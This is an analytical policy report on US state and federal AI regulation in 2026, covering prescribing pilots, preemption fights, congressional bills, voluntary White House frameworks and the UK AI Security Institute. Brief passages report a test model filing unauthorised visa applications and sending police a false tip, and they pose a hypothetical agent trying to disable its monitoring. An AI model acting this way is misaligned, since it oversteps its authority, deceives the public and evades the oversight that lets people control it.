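These reviews should catch frequent mistakes, such as treating another skin condition as acne, but are less likely to catch rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients experienced it. Even if reviewers found no dangerous errors among those 500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty is tolerable for mild skin creams but would be alarming for heart drugs. The short list of treatments is therefore at least as important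 a safeguard as the physicians.

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions in a pilot that began in January 2026. The pilot covers nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. Renewing a prescription is an easier decision than issuing one, because a human prescriber has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But a wrong renewal could do more harm than a wrongly prescribed acne cream if the patient's condition has changed or the patient now takes another drug that interacts with the renewed one.

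In October, Utah also approved pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The state brought in outside evaluators as well (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

### The federal drug regulator

Utah can relax only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell and regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats disease. It leaves regulation of the practice of medicine to the states. An AI that prescribes may be a medical device and also, in effect, practice medicine, so both federal and state rules could apply to it.

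Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation in 2016. According to FDA guidance, this exemption covers software that advises health professionals, who must be able to examine the reasons for a recommendation, but not software that advises patients directly. Nolla could argue that its AI merely advises a physician during the first stage, when a physician approves each prescription. That argument is much weaker in the later stages, when the patient can get the drug before any physician has looked at the case. The FDA can still choose not to enforce its device rules against software it considers low-risk.

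Federal drug law is another difficulty because it requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and state law determines who is licensed. Utah might argue that its agreement gives the AI equivalent authority, but a court could disagree. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, proposed to let AI count as a practitioner if both the state and the FDA authorised it. Utah's agreement leaves the federal question open and makes Nolla responsible for getting any federal permission it needs.

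### Adjusting the rules as evidence comes in

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after an incident, and Utah allowed an AI prescribing product before any national rule on AI prescribing existed. Neither state had to wait for Congress or make its policy permanent. California can lift the ban when Waymo proves that it has fixed the fault, and Utah's trial ends after a year unless the parties extend it.

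California's DMV has more power to act when something goes wrong, because it can change a company's permit without the company's consent. In Utah, all the parties, including Nolla, must sign any change to the approved proposal. The stages of physician review partly compensate for this limit by setting conditions in advance. But the stages depend on the number of patients treated, so supervision could decrease on schedule even if the early results were merely adequate.

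### Risks that cross state borders

One objection is that the products a state tests can also pose risks in other states. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in Arizona a month before the May incidents in California, and the company used the same driving system in both states. California's order protected road workers only in that state, so those elsewhere depended on Waymo's decision to pause its service. A successful trial in Utah might persuade other states to approve AI prescribing for patients who are older or sicker than those in the trial.

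The federal recall system is a partial answer for cars, since the June software update reached Waymo's vehicles in every state. California also asks companies for the same crash reports they send to NHTSA, so state and federal officials can look for the same patterns. Utah limits the trial itself. Nolla can use the agreement only for the services in its proposal, and the agreement cannot waive another state's licensing law. These limits contain the immediate risk but do not ensure other states will read the results carefully.

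### Relying on the company's data

Regulators also depend heavily on the companies for evidence. Waymo's safety committees reviewed the construction-zone incidents and decided on the recall, and the company says it notified state and federal regulators, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo will also supply much of the evidence that the DMV uses to decide whether to lift the freeway ban. Nolla is also responsible for monitoring its own AI.

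The DMV has several ways to check what companies tell it. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can demand video and sensor data about an incident, including one it learns of from the public or social media. It can also immediately suspend a company that misrepresents safety information. In Utah, outside auditors approved by the AI office can examine data from the trial after Nolla has removed patients' identities.

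These checks work better for cars than for prescriptions. When a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane, police and other drivers can film it. A patient who receives the wrong cream may simply assume that it didn't work, and nobody else will see the mistake. Utah's auditors therefore need to look at cases that nobody complained about, including those of patients who stopped using the service.

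### Could permits work for AI models?

Permits suit products with a clear purpose. The DMV can ask whether a car stops for road works, and Utah can limit an AI to a few acne treatments. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and help with laboratory work, so no short list of tests or permitted uses would cover it. A state could still require permits for particular uses, as Utah does for prescribing, and leave the general model unlicensed. But such permits would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agent.

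## Federal action and the attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could replace state AI laws with a national rule, or forbid them without replacing them. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override these laws since 2025. By early December 2026 they had not succeeded, and no federal statute displaced the state laws on frontier models. Meanwhile, the administration has made its own, mostly voluntary arrangements with AI companies.

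### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws. The bill offered no federal rules in their place, so many AI products would have faced only general laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination.

Republicans chose a budget bill because this kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Each provision of such a bill must deal with federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition on new broadband money. States that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

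Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties, including Republican governors. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, after what MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) calls "last-minute dealmaking". Supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

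House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December, and the president acted alone a few days later.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to review those laws and refer "onerous" ones to the task force. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's AI Act was the only state law the order named.

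The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny states with onerous AI laws some of the remaining funds in a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

Finally, the order called for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. It would exempt state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. But these exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force can still challenge a state child-safety law. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026.

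The order cannot itself cancel a state law, because it only instructs federal agencies. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, blocking a state law requires the Commerce Department to identify it and refer it to the task force, the Justice Department to go to court, and a judge to grant an injunction.

The task force also needs a legal argument, and the order suggests several. One is that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, but almost none of those regulations cover frontier models. Another is that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. A company could still win if a state law discriminated against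 out-of-state businesses, but the frontier laws apply equally to developers everywhere.

The funding threat has a similar weakness. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can attach a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. A state that lost broadband money could argue that the programme's statute does not mention AI. Even so, a threat can influence a legislature that does not want to risk the money or spend years in court.

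The order did not stop the larger states from adopting AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. Colorado weakened its AI Act, but its legislature had been trying to do so since 2024.

### The Justice Department in court

The Attorney General set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's complaint that state laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he said was especially hard on start-ups.

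In April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department filed its own complaint, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work.

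In its press release, the Justice Department emphasised equal protection rather than the patchwork of state laws. It said Colorado's Act violated this constitutional guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument has little bearing on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which do not deal with discrimination. Colorado replaced its Act in May, before the court ruled on the argument.

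In November 2026 the Justice Department created a second AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI, rather than to challenge state laws (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The department's other known intervention concerned a much narrower law, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification". Nudification software turns an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing intimate parts of their body. The law prohibits people who run websites or make software from letting users create such images. Penalties can reach $500,000, and victims can sue. Nearly every legislator voted for the law, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

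The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main federal statute on nudified images, makes it a crime to publish them without consent and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks. Minnesota's ban instead tries to stop people from making them. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, argued that a company could break the Minnesota law without knowing what a user had done. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described this as strict liability, in which only the result matters. xAI also said it already prohibited such images and had sued users who made them.

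xAI sued on 27 July, claiming that the ban was so broad that it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Two days later it asked for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the sequence of rulings. Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on 31 July, and on 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the case ended.

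A judge deciding whether to grant such an injunction normally considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, which side a wrong decision would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. He also found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so his ruling provides almost no evidence on whether the ban is constitutional.

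The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, which let it give its views without becoming a party to the case. It argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Constantin reports that the department took no position on the injunction. A state law can go further than federal law without conflicting with it, so that difference alone would not show that federal law preempts the ban.

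xAI appealed on the day it lost. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, suspended the ban while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court did so in one sentence and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. Judges usually consider a company's chance of winning before they grant an order like this, so the decision is mildly encouraging for xAI. Without reasons, though, it does not reveal whether the judges doubted the ban itself or only disagreed with Frank about the delay.

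The case matters for other states because companies can challenge state laws on free speech grounds without any action by Congress. A company could argue that California's SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to publish statements about risk. That claim would differ from xAI's because SB 53 requires companies to describe their own practices and does not restrict what their products can generate. Courts are often more willing to accept requirements to disclose facts about a product than bans on certain content.

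### The bills of 2026

Unlike the task force, Congress can displace many state laws at once. The most detailed attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state laws it displaced with federal duties.

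Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes those duties, which resemble SB 53's. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the draft uses the same thresholds for revenue, casualties and property damage. The penalties would be much heavier, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

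The bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people use or deploy one. A document from Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The bill itself does not distinguish federalising a law from preempting it. The document says the bill would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

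Most of the other state and city rules would probably survive. New York City's bias audits and Colorado's new law mainly concern decisions about people, while California's permits for driverless cars and Utah's prescribing pilot concern particular uses. Minnesota's ban is a harder case because, although it regulates what users can do with a tool, a company might have to retrain its model to comply and could argue that the state was regulating development. Developers often control how a model is used by changing how they train it, so courts would have to settle many such disputes.

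Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn today's floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". He is right about laws on AI development, because states could not go further than the federal rules, however strong or weak, until the three-year ban on state laws ended. The federal rules would then become a floor if they were still in force and Congress had not renewed the ban.

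Senators were negotiating a different bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters attributed these details to Senate aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear which state laws the bill would override.

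Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not resolved their disagreement about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, which could give CAISI a much stronger role than it has under its voluntary agreements.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

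The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft therefore differ on whether officials need a judge's approval before stopping a release. Suppose government testers think a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, but need another month to be sure. Under the Senate draft, officials could apparently stop the release first and defend their decision in court later. Under Anthropic's, they would have to persuade a judge first, and might fail because they could not yet show that the danger was imminent. Anthropic's approach gives more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated ban, but less against a dangerous release.

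| Proposal | Federal rules | State laws it would override | Floor or ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | A ban on state rules, with no federal standard |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Safety frameworks and fines of up to $1 million a day | Laws on developing models, for three years | Ceiling on development; states can still regulate use |
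| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care and a power to block releases | State AI laws, but exact reach unsettled | Ceiling, as reported |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Release blocked only by a court | Some, with the wording under revision | Ceiling for the laws it covers |

Other proposals before Congress include the FRONTIER Act, which appeared in July and was revised in November, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December.

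### A voluntary framework that few can read

While Congress debated, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a process for reviewing frontier models before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies would write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".

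A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The September request about AISI also applied the principle that the US government should see a model before anyone else.

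Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly claims no authority to require a licence, permit or advance approval for an AI model. A company that declined to take part would therefore not break the order. Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

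Critics think the framework is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls it "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" that Congress never authorised. A coalition asked the president to publish the framework in September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An ethics watchdog sued for the records, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

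The critics have a good point about pressure. A developer invited to join a voluntary review a few weeks after the June ban on Anthropic's models had good reason to worry about what might happen if it refused. This pressure does not make the framework legally binding, but it does make a company's agreement poor evidence that the company chose freely.

It is reasonable to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. The government could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and a company's rights of appeal. States publish all of these for their own laws, so companies can prepare and the public can judge whether officials follow the rules.

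### Must developers report incidents?

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, but it allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the controls into law.

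Ten days later, Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into its systems. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded with a statement to all AI companies, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement says companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage and prevent further incidents. It calls this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

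The statement does not create an enforceable legal duty. It cites no statute or regulation, and Curi and colleagues point out that it does not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face. It refers to the companies' memorandum with the president, apparently meaning the accord, but the accord is voluntary. According to Mascellino's description, its four layers involve reports to a company's board, not to the government. A developer that kept quiet about a harmless incident would anger the White House but would not necessarily break any federal law.

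Other federal laws might still apply to such a company. It is a crime to lie to federal officials about matters within their authority, so a developer that chose to report would have to report truthfully. If a company publicly promised to report every incident and secretly did not, the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deceiving customers. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. But these laws punish false statements, so a company could avoid breaking them by saying nothing.

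California's SB 53 is almost the reverse of the federal demand, because it has deadlines and fines but covers only a short list of serious events. The visa applications would probably not qualify, since they hurt nobody and apparently did not increase the risk of a catastrophe. The federal statement seems to cover them because it applies to "incidents" without defining the word, but this also leaves a company unable to know whether to report a model that sends one unwanted email. Because the statement has no precise deadline or definition, a state would also find it hard to accept it as an equivalent federal standard under the state's interoperability provision.

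The task force may fill some of these gaps. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a reporting system that gives early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Straits Times, citing Reuters, said that Trump's resistance to binding safety requirements "appears to be shifting". The October statement supports this as a description of his tone, but it does not yet show a change in the law.

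### One national rule or a floor?

The usual argument for a single national rule is that complying with fifty different state rules is expensive. This argument is much stronger against broad laws that affect small businesses than against frontier AI laws, which are similar to one another and mainly bind rich companies.

A better argument is that a frontier model is a national product, so one state's shutdown order could take it away from people elsewhere who cannot vote for that state's officials. The federal government also has knowledge no state can match, because it can run classified tests, ask intelligence agencies whether a hostile country is trying to steal a model, and compare incidents nationwide. If two states reached opposite conclusions about a model, someone would have to decide between them, and the federal government is the natural choice.

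This argument supports a federal ceiling only if the federal rule is good and the government enforces it. In late 2026 the federal government offered an unpublished framework and a reporting demand with no stated penalties. Replacing state laws with these would leave companies with fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

One argument for a federal floor rather than a ceiling is that Congress will probably make mistakes. If it sets the standard too low, a floor lets any state set a stricter one for its own residents, but under a ceiling only Congress can correct it, and Congress has yet to pass its first law on frontier models.

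OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack seven weeks after the Great American AI Act draft appeared, and SB 53 apparently did not require a report of it. If Congress had already enacted the draft with incident rules as narrow as California's, the same reporting gap would have existed nationwide. California's November proposals for wider reporting and mandatory testing would then probably have had to wait until the three years ended or Congress acted.

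A federal floor also has drawbacks. It would not stop California and New York from requiring incompatible tests of the same model, and the strictest large state could end up setting policy for the country. Supporters can reply that Congress could override a state rule once it caused a real conflict, but that remedy also depends on Congress acting quickly.

Baker Botts cites the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act as examples from other industries of Congress itself choosing a uniform policy. The aviation law forbids states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The Clean Air Act is more flexible about pollution from new cars. California can seek federal permission to set stricter standards, and other states can choose between California's standards and the federal ones but cannot write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

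A similar arrangement for AI would limit the patchwork of state laws while still letting the rules change, but it would depend on the federal government's willingness to give permission. In 2025 Congress and the president revoked several of the permissions California had received for its car standards.

The best choice also depends on the duty. Stricter state deadlines for reporting incidents add little to a large developer's burden, so a federal minimum that states can exceed makes sense there. A decision to block a model affects the whole country and may rest on classified evidence, so the case is much stronger for giving that decision to a single federal authority, with a right of appeal to the courts.

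### The new Congress

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will expire then, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republicans have only a few weeks left to attach preemption to another bill before Democrats control the agenda.

From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and Thune will no longer be majority leader. A broad moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 is therefore very unlikely. A narrower federal limit on state laws is still possible, because Democrats disagree about preemption. Trahan helped write the House draft despite a campaign against it in her own state, and Klobuchar joined talks on a bill that would override state laws. Democrats will probably be better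 able to demand stronger federal duties in return for preemption.

They will not be able to legislate alone. Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Senate Republicans can also block most bills by refusing to end debate. A federal law that set strong minimum duties without preempting state laws would therefore need support from Republicans who have so far wanted to limit those laws.

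Congressional committees do not need the president's signature to demand the unpublished framework, question officials under oath or ask about the legal basis for the October reporting demand. The administration may resist in court, but its task force will soon have decisions to explain, since its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The change of control does not cancel the December 2025 order, so the Justice Department can keep challenging state laws.

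## What contact the UK institute has had with American states

There is no public record of a formal agreement between AISI and an American state or city, or of AISI staff testifying to a state legislature, giving evidence to a state working group or visiting a state regulator. The documented links are indirect. Californian officials have relied on an international report that AISI helps produce, and any state can use AISI's free testing software.

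### The public record

AISI has announced partnerships with public bodies in France, the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, and with companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices. None of its announcements concerns a state or city. AISI publicises even fairly small partnerships, so this is good evidence that it has no formal agreement with a state. It is much weaker evidence against informal contact, because officials do not announce every call, and British diplomats in San Francisco could arrange meetings that never appear under AISI's name.

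Californian documents also show no direct contact. Bommasani and colleagues listed the experts who reviewed a draft of their 2025 report for the governor, and gave none of them an AISI affiliation. They also received more than 60 public comments, mostly from universities, companies and non-profits, but summarised them without names, so AISI could have sent one. For the state's November 2026 report, the Governor of California named four outside advisers and described none of them as having worked for AISI.

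Freedom of information requests might reveal more. AISI is part of a government department, so it must answer them under British law. American states have similar laws for their own agencies, though all of these laws have exemptions.

### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 AISI announced that it would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. It planned to recruit a technical team under a research director, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. Ministers wanted to hire specialists from the area and be close to the largest AI companies. AISI added that the office would help it work "hand in glove with the US", and in its announcement it named the federal institute as its intended partner.

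These aims did not include working with California's government. The office is about 90 miles from Sacramento, the state capital. AISI has published very little about the office since 2024, so it is unclear how many people work there or whether they meet state officials.

### Inspect

A state can use Inspect, AISI's testing software, without an agreement. AISI released it in spring 2024, and anyone may download and change it. To build a test, an evaluator supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, any tools it may use, and a scoring method. The software can score an answer by comparing it with the correct one or by having another model grade it. It also records each exchange with the model, so a second team can check the result or repeat the test.

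AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for running AI agents in sealed environments, and software for analysing the long records that agents produce. One 2026 addition, optstop, continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. That would help a state with a small budget, since long tests of agents are expensive.

No state agency is publicly known to use AISI's tools, but New York may soon have a good reason to. Daws (2026) reports in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* that the state launched an AI research centre at Binghamton University in November 2026, and that its remit includes testing frontier systems independently. If the centre used AISI's Inspect tool, it could run AISI's published tests and compare its scores with AISI's.

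To match AISI's abilities, the New York centre would need specialists as well as the software, because AISI keeps some of its tasks private and the centre would have to design new ones. It would also need money for computing, and developers' permission to test unreleased models or versions with weaker safeguards.

### How an international report influenced California

AISI's best-documented influence on a state came through the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on AI's abilities and risks. The British government commissioned the report, and Yoshua Bengio led it. AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024, and IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions* says the secretariat for the 2026 edition is inside the institute.

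Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the international report, which 96 experts contributed to. They also took from it the idea of an "evidence dilemma" between regulating too early and too late, which became a central argument for SB 53.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also cited the international report repeatedly in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill for a hearing that September. The committee used the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole) and its evidence on cyber attacks and loss of control.

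Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and Deborah Raji contributed to both the international report and California's, and Bengio reviewed California's draft. Alondra Nelson, who also contributed to the international report, was one of the four advisers on the state's November 2026 proposals. Another adviser, Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, AISI's American partner. Reich brought California knowledge of how a government testing institute works, but his role is not evidence of contact with the British one.

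AISI helped to organise research that California used, but these links do not show that it shaped the state's policy. Independent experts wrote the international report, and Californians decided what to do with it.

AISI's own testing had less influence. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that pre-release testing by the British and American institutes "may provide some guidance" on which risk evaluations a law could rely on. The legislature instead used revenue and computing power to define which companies and models SB 53 covers, so it did not need to settle that question. The experts recommended that states borrow technical skill from federal institutions and did not mention foreign ones.

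State officials may now learn about AISI's tests from the companies, because SB 53 requires developers' model reports to cover any part that outside evaluators played. If AISI had tested a large developer's model for catastrophic risks before release, the developer would probably have to mention it. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework, and could cite testing guidance from the international network AISI belongs to.

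A good result from AISI cannot substitute for complying with a duty under state law. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the interoperability provisions in California, New York and Illinois cover only federal standards. British guidance could count only if a federal body such as CAISI adopted it and a state then accepted the federal version.

### What a state may agree with a foreign government

The US Constitution forbids states from entering into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". A separate provision, the Compact Clause, requires a state to get the consent of Congress to make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Read literally, the clause could cover something as harmless as a student exchange.

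The Supreme Court has read the Compact Clause narrowly since 1893, when it decided a border dispute between Virginia and Tennessee. States need Congress's consent only for agreements that might increase their power at the federal government's expense. In later cases on interstate agreements, the court asked whether the states had created a joint body with regulatory power, whether one state's action depended on another's, and whether each could freely reverse its decision.

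Courts can also block state action that interferes with national foreign policy, even if no statute forbids it. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims differently, and five of the nine justices found that the law undermined those agreements.

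The closest precedent for an agreement on AI is a court case about carbon permits. California and the Canadian province of Quebec both limit greenhouse gases by making large polluters hold permits for their emissions. They linked their markets in 2014, so companies in either place could use permits from the other. The first Trump administration sued California in 2019, arguing that the state had made an unlawful agreement with a foreign government.

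A federal trial judge, William Shubb, ruled for California twice in 2020. In March he found that the link was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed consent, because it did not resemble a political alliance and California could still withdraw or change its own rules. In July he rejected the claim that the link interfered with foreign policy, because the government had not identified a clear federal policy that the link contradicted. The government appealed but dropped the case after President Biden took office, so no higher court has ruled on the link. Other judges do not have to follow Shubb's decision.

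An agreement to share testing methods with AISI should be easier to defend than California's link with Quebec, which made permits from a foreign government valid in the state. That might not be true if California promised to block any model that AISI judged dangerous. Such a promise would give a foreign government power over an American product, and the Justice Department could argue much more persuasively that the state needed the consent of Congress.

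The department might also argue that a state agreement interfered with the Technology Prosperity Deal, in which the two national governments named CAISI as AISI's partner. That argument looks weak because the deal is not legally binding and does not make the partnership exclusive.

### Britain's agreements with states

Britain already has memoranda on economic cooperation with 11 American states, including Washington and Florida, according to Modern Power Systems' *UK California strengthen clean energy ties*. States cannot lower tariffs, which are a federal matter, but they can recognise British professional qualifications or help British firms find customers.

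On 16 February 2026, California became the twelfth state to sign a memorandum with the UK, according to The Independent's *Britain strengthens ties with California*. Ed Miliband, the British energy secretary, and Governor Newsom signed the agreement, which mainly concerns clean energy and climate change. The UK Government's *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026) also lists AI as a subject for research cooperation, alongside quantum technology and fusion, but contains nothing about testing models or regulating developers.

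Its terms could be adapted for AI. The right-hand column of this table is a hypothetical example.

| Subject | Clean energy memorandum | A possible AI memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Lead bodies | Britain's energy department and California's environmental agency | AISI and California's emergency services office |
| Activities | Policy discussions, joint projects, training and research | Training state staff, comparing test methods, joint tests of open-weight models |
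| Costs | Each side pays its own | Same |
| Staff | Remain under their own employer | Same |
| Legal force | None | Same |
| Length | Five years, but either side can leave at any time | Same |
| Confidential information | No specific rules | Detailed rules on what each side may share |

The Cabinet Office's October 2026 partnership with Canada offers a model for the activities, since it covers evaluation methods, possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests. California could also borrow from its own agreement with Denmark. The State of California's *Denmark MOU 2025* (2025) disclaims legal force in the same words as the British memorandum, but it adds annual meetings of senior officials to review progress, without which a voluntary agreement can easily become inactive.

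The two governments might not need a new document, because the clean energy memorandum allows "any other mutually acceptable forms of cooperation" and they can amend it in writing. But the energy and environmental officials who run it have no responsibility for frontier models, so a separate agreement would be clearer.

President Trump objected to the clean energy memorandum on the day Newsom signed it. He said it was "inappropriate" for Newsom to make such agreements and for Britain to deal with him, according to E&E News' *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal ‘inappropriate’*. His remarks had no legal effect. Part of his hostility was personal and may fade when Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom in January 2027. But Trump's administration also challenges state AI laws in court, so it would have another reason to dislike an agreement that helped California enforce such a law.

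### Would an AI agreement be worthwhile?

States can demand information from developers and fine them, but they have few people who can judge technical evidence. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. A state can use that evidence only if someone in its government can interpret it.

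Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, tells California in a confidential summary that its agent tried to disable monitoring in one of 500 tests. A state official would need to know whether the tests were realistic, whether the agent recognised them as tests, and whether it had enough time to find a way round the monitor. AISI has studied all of these problems, so it could teach the official what to ask without seeing the summary itself.

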